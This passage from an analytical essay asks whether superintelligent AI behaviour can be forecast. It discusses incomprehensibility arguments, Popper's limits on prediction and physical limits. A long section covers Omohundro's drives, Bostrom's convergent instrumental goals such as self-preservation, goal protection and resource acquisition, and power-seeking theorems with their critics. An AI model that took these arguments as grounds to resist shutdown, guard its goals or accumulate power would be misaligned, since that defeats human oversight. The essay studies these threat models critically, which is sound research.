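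Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that we cannot avoid the problem of prediction by appealing to an AI's goals. They consider three views of what such a goal is. It may be a summary of what the system tends to do, but then you have to predict its behaviour before you can know its goal. It may be something the system learned in training, but then we cannot tell from the training what it learned. Their example is a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. People assume that its goal is to solve mazes, until somebody gives it red paint and it starts painting the ground. Or the goal may be something engineers wrote directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that knowing a goal of this kind would solve the problem, but they consider such goals a technological fantasy for the sort of AI that companies are building.

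Their objection to the first view seems too strong. A summary of past behaviour can be good, though not conclusive, evidence about future behaviour, and nobody calls it circular to expect Kasparov to keep trying to win. Arbital recommends this approach. If the results an agent has brought about so far have a compact description, you can guess that they are its goal and expect similar results in future, without predicting its next action.

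The approach is least reliable when circumstances change, which is when people would most need it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who can watch what an AI does in one environment but cannot look inside it. Two accounts of how the AI understands the world may both fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different decisions in a new environment. The observer may still be able to rule out some decisions, and in favourable cases all but one. By Nielsen's standard, ruling out even one decision is a forecast, though it may tell people much less than they want to know.

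Uncertainty about an agent's goal limits how confidently anyone can predict the result. Suppose you are 98.7% sure that an agent will get what it wants, but only 60% sure that you know what that is. Leaving aside the chance that some other goal would lead to the same result, you should be about 59% sure of the outcome. If the agent becomes more capable, the first figure rises towards 100%, but your confidence in the outcome can't exceed 60% unless you learn more about the goal, perhaps from how its makers trained it.

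## Could a superintelligence be beyond our understanding?

Learning more about an agent's goal helps a forecaster only if people can understand that goal. Vinge doubted that they could. He thought superhuman minds might be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish, in which case nobody could explain to us what those minds were doing.

### Goldfish and butterflies

In a passage that the philosopher Max More reprinted in a 2024 obituary, Vinge imagined bringing Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine. Vinge wrote that you could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". He held that ordinary technical progress leaves people in Twain's position, while the singularity would leave them in the goldfish's. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview by Kelly (1995), he said the closest analogy to the end of the human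 era was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom.

In the 1998 symposium, Hanson rejected the idea that minds fall on a single scale, with each one baffling to those far below it. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language, which lets them state and follow claims about almost anything, and Hanson noted that our best theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp distinction between general systems and much more restricted ones. Even rather stupid computer programs can use most things if people spell them out in enough detail. On this view Twain is the right comparison for us, because we might be much slower than a superintelligence but would still be general systems, as it would be.

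Hanson (1998) had made a related argument two months earlier in *Incomprehensible Minds*. He wrote that if the minds that matter most in future will be incomprehensible, then the sciences of mind must be missing all the important concepts. He found this hard to believe, because existing concepts already let people imagine a "zoo" of possible minds and ask which kinds somebody would want to build. He admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him, but he thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important.

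Hanson was agreeing with Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the symposium, who saw a tension in the idea of an incomprehensible AI. People who expect computers to become superintelligent usually rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that one general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan thought it incoherent to rely on this thesis and then assume that the resulting machine does something no general-purpose computer could do.

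This is a good objection to magic, but "enough time" could be very long. Someone working through even Deep Blue's program by hand would need years to reproduce one second of its search, and might still not know what the calculation was for.

The software developer Hal Finney (1998) accepted the comparison with lower animals but argued that it proves less than people assume. Insects probably have no understanding at all, he wrote, so their failure to understand humans tells us little. They do have a working model of their surroundings, which lets a butterfly find flowers and avoid predators. Finney therefore asked whether this model predicts humans successfully at its own level of detail, and he thought it does reasonably well. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice, ants and cockroaches have prospered around humans with equally crude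 models. So we might draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

Finney's argument refutes the strong unpredictability claim, but it is weaker as reassurance. Butterflies flee from large animals because over millions of years the ones that didn't flee tended to get eaten, and people have no such history with superintelligences. Finney also picked insects that had done well, unlike the Rocky Mountain locust. It swarmed over North American farmland in its trillions in the 1870s but was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because settlers had ploughed up the river valleys where it laid its eggs, a danger that was not part of any locust's model of the world.

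Vinge had no decisive argument against Hanson and rested some of his case on analogies with distributed computer systems. In a post to the Extropians list on 19 September 1998, he added that he thought the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Human minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological changes, but he doubted that they would cope with this one. He also imagined networks in which some of the component processes were at least as capable as a person, and expected them to do "weird things" to the notion of a lasting self.

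That makes forecasting harder, because much of what we know about human behaviour assumes one mind per body. Promises and punishments, for example, work partly because the person who makes the promise or commits the crime will still be around later. But Vinge explained the difficulty in a couple of sentences, and his readers understood it. It gives us reason to expect such minds to be unfamiliar, but not to conclude that we couldn't understand them.

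The goldfish comparison holds literally only if there is a further threshold as far beyond language as language is beyond anything a goldfish has. Nobody has described such a threshold, but that is only weak evidence against one, since a goldfish could not have described language either. So Vinge could not support his intuition, and Hanson's argument is good but falls short of proof.

### Explanations come afterwards

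Even if Hanson is right that a patient teacher could explain to us whatever a superintelligence had done, a forecaster has to work out beforehand what it will do. Twain could have followed an explanation of the internet in 1997, but that does not mean he could have worked it out in 1897.

Twain came closer than most. In an 1898 story he described the "telelectroscope", a device connected to the world's telephone lines that let people on opposite sides of the globe see and talk to one another. He started from the telephone, which he knew well, and added pictures. The story contains nothing like software, and it is hard to see how he could have thought of it.

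Hanson had a partial answer. He saw little reason to think that people were incapable of developing whatever new concepts of mind they needed, and he pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. If people developed the missing concepts before a superintelligence acted on them, they could use them to forecast. The quantum example shows that people learn quickly once they know what to study, but not that they would develop these concepts in time.

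Explanations can also be too long to help. In one seven-piece chess position that computers have solved, a player can force checkmate but needs 549 moves to do it. Anyone with the right database can confirm that each move is correct, but even strong players have little idea why most of them are. Although the rules of chess are simple, there may be no explanation of these moves much shorter than the list of positions.

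Hanson thought limits like this applied only to individuals, since groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one of them. Sullivan made the same point about the Boeing 747, having heard that no one person fully understands it. But engineers deliberately divide an aircraft into parts so that a hydraulics specialist doesn't need to know much about radar. A superintelligence designing something for its own use would have no particular reason to make it easy to divide among human specialists.

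On the other hand, people often forecast what they do not understand. Passengers who do not know how a 747 works still predict, nearly always correctly, that it will land. Bostrom conceded in the symposium that we might be no more able to imagine what posthumans' lives feel like from the inside than goldfish are to imagine ours, but he thought we could still usefully predict many aspects of their behaviour. This seems right. Someone who has never enjoyed opera can still predict that the audience will applaud at the end of a famous aria.

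### Winning by options nobody would recognise

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can neither hold all its possible strategies in our minds nor make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable at chess for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play. It is easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board. An agent can be uncontainable even if it is less intelligent than us overall, because it may search among possibilities that people find hard to think about. Yudkowsky reads most anecdotes about AI programs that surprise their makers this way.

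An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts we don't and can use them to win in ways that we would not recognise in advance as successful. The Arbital article gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They would see the point of bringing cold water from the river and running it over the walls or floor. A sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them unless somebody explained it or switched one on.

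The example is a good one because so few facts are missing. An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate in a coil inside the house, which draws heat out of the air. It then compresses the vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors, so the vapour releases its heat there and turns back into liquid. People in the eleventh century knew that a wet cloth cools the skin as it dries. They did not know that compressing a vapour could make it release the same heat somewhere else, so they could not have understood from the sketch how the machine cools a house.

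The argument that superintelligences would be strongly uncontainable starts from the idea of a rich domain, which Arbital defines as one where more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because anyone can explore it completely. Rich domains are also more likely to contain rules that we don't know, and Yudkowsky counts human psychology as one such domain. He asks what upper limit people in the tenth century would have set on twentieth-century technology, based on their understanding of the world. It would presumably have been far too low, and we may be no better placed to set low limits on what a superintelligence could do.

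People in the tenth century had no tested physics, however. Ours is incomplete, but it has survived a very large number of attempts to find exceptions. How far the comparison holds therefore depends on how much we still have to learn in a given field. We know all the rules of chess, so a chess program can surprise us but cannot exploit a rule we have never heard of. We must still have a great deal to learn about medicine and the psychology of persuasion, so Yudkowsky's comparison is persuasive there. It is a much weaker reason to doubt, say, that energy is conserved.

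The condition is only that we would not recognise the option "in advance", so we might still recognise it after seeing its results. An eleventh-century householder who felt cold air coming out of the machine would be convinced. People can discover that a strange medicine works by testing it on volunteers, without knowing why. Testing doesn't help with actions that happen only once or plans whose effects take decades to appear, which are the cases that worry people most.

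Finally, strong uncontainability concerns an agent's methods, and people can sometimes foresee a result without knowing the methods behind it, as a novice can foresee losing to a chess program. Strong uncontainability most weakens forecasts that something won't happen because every listed way it could happen looks blocked, since these forecasts assume that the list is complete.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

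All these comparisons depend on a gap in ability or knowledge between us and the agent. The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument that needs no such gap. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows laws of development that allow us to forecast it. Mises Wire gives the core of his case as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of human history.
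2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of human history.

The second step is the most interesting philosophically. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, quotes Popper's reason for it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the idea would already have existed, so it could not have been a future discovery.

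Alasdair MacIntyre took up the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined a Stone Age conversation in which one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, and the first explains that it will have a rim, spokes and a hub. The first speaker then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, because stating the prediction requires working out the concept, which is then no longer in the future.

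Unlike Vinge's Principle, Popper's and MacIntyre's argument applies even when the forecaster is as intelligent as the agent being forecast. Physicists cannot write down next year's new ideas in physics, even though next year's physicists will be no cleverer. A superintelligence also could not predict the content of its own future discoveries without making them early.

The argument rules out forecasting the content of new ideas, but not forecasting that somebody will have them, or when. In 1990 the organisers of the Human Genome Project planned to finish reading human DNA by 2005, and they finished in 2003. They forecast that people would know the sequence, roughly when, and how many letters it would have, even though they could not yet write it out.

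Sometimes people can even forecast part of the content, if the new thing fits concepts they already have. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about six times that of water. Chemists discovered gallium four years later, with an atomic weight of about 70 and a density of 5.9. Popper could reply that Mendeleev already had this knowledge in 1871 and that only the confirmation came later. That is fair, but it makes the argument less of a problem for forecasters, since they aim to know things before they are confirmed. MacIntyre's word "radically" matters here, because atomic weight and density were already established concepts, whereas the rim and hub were new when the wheel was invented.

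As stated, 3 also does not follow from 2, because knowledge can influence history without influencing everything in it. Popper saw this, and wrote that his argument rules out prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects what happens. He accepted that economists could predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Superintelligent agents would presumably make discoveries much faster than we do, so less of what happened in their world would be exempt from his argument.

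Some forecasting would still be possible, though, because the uses of a discovery can be easier to foresee than the discovery itself. A thoughtful person in the eleventh century could not have described an air conditioner, but could have predicted that people in hot places would keep looking for ways to cool their houses and would adopt a cheap one if they found it. Whatever they found would also have to obey any physical limits that the forecaster had got right.

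New concepts can change what people look for as well as how they get it. Nobody in 1850 was trying to reduce their exposure to radioactivity, because nobody knew it existed. Forecasting that an agent will seek a solution therefore works only for problems the forecaster can already name. With a superintelligence, the forecaster must also be right that the agent has the problem at all, and people who expect it to want a cool house may be projecting their own wants onto it.

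Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017) applies Popper's criticisms of historical prophecy to Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of the singularity, which rest on supposed exponential laws of technological development. Perone objects to presenting personal visions of the future as science, not to making such predictions or to research on the ethics of AI. This objection seems reasonable against anyone who treats a curve that has risen for some decades as a law of history. It has much less force against a conditional forecast, such as what an agent with a given goal would do in given circumstances, which is closer to the kind Popper allowed.

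### Learning from stronger machines

Chess programs offer a small test of whether people can learn ideas from a machine that plays much better than they do. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it could develop ideas that no human had taught it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

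Researchers began with AlphaZero's internal activity, the lists of numbers that its neural network computes for each position. They compared the numbers for lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those for worse alternatives, and treated each pattern that separated the two as a candidate concept. They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another network on a few positions that illustrated it and checked whether that network chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. To test whether it was novel, they checked whether the patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than the patterns in human games did.

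Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles built around the chosen concepts, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's choice more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

This supports Hanson, since the players learned at least something that AlphaZero had worked out without human help, and they learned it from examples alone, without a verbal explanation. But there were only four players, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The first filter matters more for the question of incomprehensible minds. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that they could not teach to another network, so we cannot infer from the experiment what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. Nobody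 foresaw these concepts either, and the grandmasters learned them only after AlphaZero had found them.

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison of finding a proof with following one, because people can check a proof whoever wrote it. In January 2026, AI systems settled a question Paul Erdős had asked about factorials, number 728 in a public catalogue of his problems. Kevin Barreto ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic. Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nat Sothanaphan then rewrote the proof in ordinary mathematical prose in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

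The proof centres on finding numbers m and k such that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) exactly, where the binomial coefficient C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. This always works when k is 1. If m is 5, for example, C(6, 1) is 6 and C(10, 5) is 252, which is 6 times 42. The hard part is finding pairs that work while k grows in proportion to the logarithm of m.

The proof handles one prime number at a time, using a theorem that Ernst Kummer published in 1852. The number of times a prime p divides C(a + b, a) equals the number of carries when you add a and b in base p. So for each prime, it is enough that adding m to itself produces at least as many carries as adding k to m. A counting argument then shows that infinitely many values of m meet this condition for every prime at once.

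A mathematics student can follow all of this without learning a new concept, and the main tool was more than 170 years old. People had not found the proof, probably in part because few had looked hard for it. The machine solved the problem by a route that people could recognise at once, which is the opposite of strong uncontainability. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because mathematicians agree on what counts as correct and Lean can certify even a proof that no human has understood. No program could check every step of a superintelligence's proposed change to a country's pension system and confirm that it would work.

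## What can be derived from first principles?

### Limits on every agent

A superintelligence must obey the laws of physics, so people can know some things about it without knowing anything about its mind. In the 1998 symposium, Nielsen suggested looking for futures that those laws exclude, and gave examples from relativity, quantum mechanics and computer science.

The example from relativity was sending a signal faster than light. Anyone who could do that could also send messages into the past. Suppose a spaceship passes Earth at 60% of the speed of light, and both carry transmitters whose messages arrive instantly. At that speed a moving clock runs slow by a factor of 1.25. Ten years after the ship has passed, Earth sends it a question, which arrives when the ship's clock shows eight years. From the ship's point of view, Earth is moving, so only 6.4 years have passed there. The ship's instant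 reply reaches Earth 3.6 years before Earth sends the question. Nobody has observed a message arriving from the future, so physicists have good reason to think that no agent can signal faster than light.

In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. A photon can be polarised horizontally (H), vertically (V), or in a combination of the two, H + V. Suppose a machine turns H into HH and V into VV. In quantum mechanics, a machine's output for a combination is the combination of its outputs for each part, so it turns H + V into HH + VV. But two copies of H + V would be (H + V)(H + V), which is HH + HV + VH + VV. A machine that copies H and V correctly must therefore fail on H + V. The proof uses only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that someone who knew all the laws of physics might still have much to work out about what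 they forbid.

The computer science example is Succinct Circuit Value. Working out the output of a circuit of simple logic gates is easy if you have a list of all the gates. In this problem, the list is replaced by a short rule that gives, for any gate number, the type of that gate and the gates that feed it. If the gate numbers have 300 binary digits, the rule can describe about 10^90 gates, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Theorists have proved that on an ordinary computer the time needed for the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the rule's length. Most theorists expect the same to be true of quantum computers, but the standard proof does not cover them. Nielsen thought the quantum case had also been proved.

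Limits like these rule out some futures without favouring any of the rest. A probe that leaves Earth in 2100 cannot reach the nearest star before 2104, but that doesn't mean anybody will send one. Nielsen admitted that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting". They are also only as reliable as the physics behind them, and in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) allowed that a superintelligence might exploit physical phenomena that nobody has discovered.

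### Showing what is possible

Engineers can also use known physics to show that something can be done. The nanotechnology researcher K. Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering, which means designing a machine that nobody can build yet and calculating whether it would work. The designer uses well-understood effects and leaves wide safety margins, but does not have to find the best design or know how anyone will manufacture it. If the calculations show that a cautious design would work, a more capable agent should be able to do at least as well. Exploratory engineering therefore sets a lower bound on what an agent can do, in addition to the upper bound set by physical limits.

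The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar for space travel in 1903. He showed that a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. In modern figures, burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The full rocket must therefore weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as much as the empty one. Building such a rocket is difficult but possible, and dropping empty tanks on the way makes it easier.

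Tsiolkovsky was right about this 54 years before Sputnik, the first satellite. He could calculate what would work, but he couldn't calculate which fuel engineers would choose. He had proposed hydrogen, and Sputnik's rocket burned kerosene.

A calculation can also leave out a decisive effect. Drexler has used the method to argue that machines could assemble products molecule by molecule. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the chemistry would not allow it, and nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind.

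### From goals to means

To predict what an agent will do from what it can do, a forecaster needs a premise about how it chooses. The usual premise, taken from economics, is that the agent is rational. A rational agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, argued from this premise that systems with very different goals would share several tendencies, which he called drives. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from his research group's website, explains them with a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would win no more games if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to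 improve its own program, because a better program wins more, and to protect its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if someone changed the goal to winning at draughts. More computing power would also help it win, so it has a reason to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro also expected such systems to clarify their goals until they could express them as a single utility function, partly because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers cocoa to tea, coffee to cocoa, and tea to coffee, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one it prefers. Starting with tea, it pays to swap for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea. It is now three pence poorer with the same drink, and would be willing to make the same trades again. Nobody can exploit an expected-utility maximiser in this way.

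Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge, and nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns. The argument does not require the robot to fear being switched off. A drive in this sense is only a default, which the agent will act on unless something else in its goals counts against it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. Bostrom argued that some forecasting is still possible, because some means are useful for almost any final goal in a wide range of situations and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He called these means convergent instrumental goals and discussed five.

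Self-preservation is useful because an agent that continues to exist can keep working toward its goal. However, software that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

An agent also has a reason to keep its present final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Bostrom thought this even more fundamental than survival, but listed several exceptions. For instance, if others can read an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it unless it values keeping its word for its own sake. The agent might then do better by making keeping its word a new final goal.

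Cognitive enhancement leads to better decisions, but it takes time and effort. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom thought that enhancement would be extremely valuable to an agent in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

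Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, but what counts as better depends on who is judging. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons, because the looms would make their skills worthless.

Finally, an agent with advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Bostrom argued that even a modest goal might not limit how much of them an agent would seek. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to count them again and again. Each count would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

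Bostrom thought that forecasts of this kind would be more accurate for smarter agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them achieve their goals, though their specific actions might remain unpredictable.

### The colonisation wave

In 1998 Bostrom made a much more specific forecast. He thought people could predict "with a reasonable degree of confidence" that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation, spreading into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His 2012 paper gives the reasoning. A probe that can build copies of itself from the materials it finds has to be launched only once, so colonising space would take very few of the agent's own resources. The agent could use the resources it gained for almost any goal. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use them to calculate better ways to run the planet and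 to build stronger defences around it.

The conclusion needs several premises that are easy to overlook.

- The agent has no serious rivals. Otherwise they may already have taken everything within reach, or it may have to spend its resources on dealing with them. Bostrom accepted that we do not fully understand how uncertainty about rivals would affect an agent's reasons.
- Fast, self-copying probes are possible and cheap. Exploratory engineering might support this, but nobody has built one.
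- More resources always help the agent at least a little, as in the paperclip example.
- The agent is patient. Bostrom pointed out that if it discounts the future at a steady rate, the costs and benefits of later launches shrink together, so an expansion worth starting is also worth continuing. But every probe costs something at launch and pays off only on arrival. If an agent halved the value of a benefit for each year of delay, a star eight years' travel away would be worth less than 1/250 of its face value.
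- Nothing else the agent values counts against expansion. It might want to leave other planets untouched, or have promised to.
- The colonies keep the agent's goals. A colony 100 light years away would wait at least 200 years for the answer to a question, and if its goals changed in the meantime, the agent would have created a rival.

If each of these six premises had a probability of 90%, and they were independent, the probability that all six were true would be only about 53%. A chain of plausible steps can therefore support much less confidence than any one of them. A colonisation wave could be more likely than 53%, because it could also start in other ways, such as several rivals racing to claim the nearest stars.

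If superintelligences often arise in the universe and usually expand, we might expect to see signs of them, but astronomers have found none. Vinge had suggested that we haven't noticed other civilisations because they have become too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this because he expected them to spread. The lack of signs doesn't show that superintelligences don't expand, because they may be rare or too far away for their light to have reached us.

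### Counting options

Omohundro and Bostrom used examples to argue that some means are useful for most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of this claim mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. A reward function, which lists the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal.

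A small example shows the central idea. An agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, A, while the right door lets the agent choose between three others, B, C and D. The agent cares only about where it ends up. We don't know what it wants, so we draw a value for each end state independently from the same distribution, with a negligible chance of ties. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes left one time in four and right three times in four. If A means being switched off, three quarters of the goals drawn this way give the agent a reason to avoid it, even though we never assumed that it wants to survive.

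Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from that state, on average, across the goals it might have. If the values of end states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 when the agent can reach one end state, 2/3 when it can choose between two, and 3/4 when it can choose among three. An action is power-seeking if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does.

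The result depends on how we draw the values. If A's value can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, while the others stay between 0 and 1, the agent goes right only 37.5% of the time. If B, C and D are so alike that they always have the same value, they amount to one option, and the agent goes right half the time. If we know that the agent's makers rewarded it for reaching A, it will never go right. Turner and colleagues note that power has the same weakness. If the only state with any reward is one the agent can never leave, that state has the most power.

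They therefore proved a result that doesn't depend on choosing a distribution. Any four different values, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The largest value lands on A in 6 of these arrangements and on B, C or D in the other 18, so the agent goes right in three quarters of them. In the general theorem the share is at least half, provided that the options on one side include a copy of those on the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this minimum to three quarters for avoiding one dead end in a small example. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

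However, a share of arrangements is not a probability. For an agent that wants A, the theorem shows only that most rearrangements of its goal would send it to the right, which doesn't help predict what this particular agent will do. As with Nielsen's equal probabilities, the share also depends on how the modeller lists the outcomes. Listing "switched off on Monday" and "switched off on Tuesday" separately would give a different share.

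### Random desires

If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, we might treat a superintelligence's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an imaginary agent called Sia would do if her desires were drawn this way. The value she places on each complete way the world could go, including what she does in it, is drawn independently, and none of these values tends to be higher than the others.

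Gallow proved that when two actions have different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. So if Sia can only seize a power station or dance, each is equally likely. For most of Bostrom's list, including survival, cognitive enhancement, technology and resources, Gallow concluded that we should not consider Sia more likely than not to choose them.

Gallow did find three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with a certain outcome may be worth a great deal or very little, while an action with many possible outcomes is worth their average, which is usually close to the middle. So when Sia has three or more actions to choose from, the best is more likely to be one with a fairly certain outcome. In one of his examples, Sia picks the three actions with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

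In many simple decisions, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires now would make her choose the first. The change gains her nothing if she already prefers the first prize, and leaves her worse off by her current desires if she prefers the second.

She also tends to favour actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose each day for five days she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she will probably wait on the first day. This agrees with the option-counting result.

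Gallow pointed out that wanting more choices is not the same as wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again each time she survives. On his assumptions, she will probably play. He also argued that something can be useful without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

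An online critic replied that Gallow's models omit the actions that matter, the ones that put an agent in a better position to act later. The critic suggested a model with a million time steps, in which an agent can improve its technology early and so make every later action more effective. Any two complete sequences of actions might be equally likely to be preferred, but nearly all of the best sequences could still begin by improving technology.

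An example shows how both could be true. Suppose an agent stands at the middle corner of a street with 21 corners and has two hours to get to its favourite. It can walk one corner an hour, or spend the first hour fetching a bicycle and then reach any corner in the second. Given any two corners, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But walking will get it to only five of the 21, so if its favourite is one of the other 16, it has to fetch the bicycle first.

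Gallow replied that two biases would have opposite effects in the critic's model. More plans would include the early improvement, but those plans would also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. The critic answered that the technology would still help in a fully predictable model with the same number of later choices, where neither bias would apply.

I think the underlying disagreement is about what random desires are like. The bicycle is useful because the agent cares only about where it ends up. Gallow lets Sia care about every detail of how she gets there, and gives each complete history its own unrelated value. On that assumption, a better tool helps her only if it gives her more histories to choose from. Other readers objected that an agent would normally value similar worlds similarly. This seems right, since a person who wants a cup of tea won't feel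 completely differently about it if somebody moves a chair in the next room. But Gallow also had a fair reply, which was that people who say most goals favour seeking power should specify which distribution of goals they mean.

### How much would an agent try to get?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected to the inference that because resources are useful, an agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of them. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, but Sharadin argued that this account must also specify which alternative the action is being compared with.

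Sharadin gave the example of a man called Brett, who is more likely to achieve whatever he wants if he eats people than if he eats poison. This gives Brett a reason to eat people rather than poison, but it should not worry us unless those are his only options. Similarly, a superintelligence almost always has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but it will rarely face that choice. It would be dangerous if it had a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, and Sharadin argued that many goals do not give it such a reason. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

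Bostrom's paperclip example suggests a reply. A million dollars might slightly raise the chance of getting the gum, for instance if the shop were closed and Sharadin needed a taxi to another one. An agent that cared only about the gum would value even that small improvement. But getting the money also carries risks. If the agent is already 99.9% sure of success, it can gain at most 0.1 percentage points, so any plan that adds more risk of failure than that would be a mistake.

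Goals without an end point, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are a harder case for Sharadin's argument. He replied that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He also argued that even if extreme resources would help with such a goal, they are harder to get than moderate ones, and failing in the attempt could be more devastating.

How convincing this is depends on how easily the agent could succeed. Some people told Gallow that the costs would be low for a superintelligence. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about its desires. His objection applies to costs such as time taken from something the agent enjoys, but less to the risk of failure, which should generally fall as an agent becomes more capable.

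*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those means, and that they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The last claim needs much more support than the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice all the others for one.

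Thorstad argued that neither informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues establishes the last claim. The claim may still be true, and a forecaster who knew that an agent had a single open-ended goal and could easily overpower everyone would have good reason to believe it. Tarsney (2025) used decision theory to reach a similar conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He found some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thought it might not predict much, since we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, a fleet of ships gives more power than a laboratory to an agent that wants to move cargo, but not to one that wants to cure a disease. Tarsney thought the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent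 that can do nearly everything doesn't have to choose between the ships and the laboratory, or worry much about being stopped.

### What the drives argument needs

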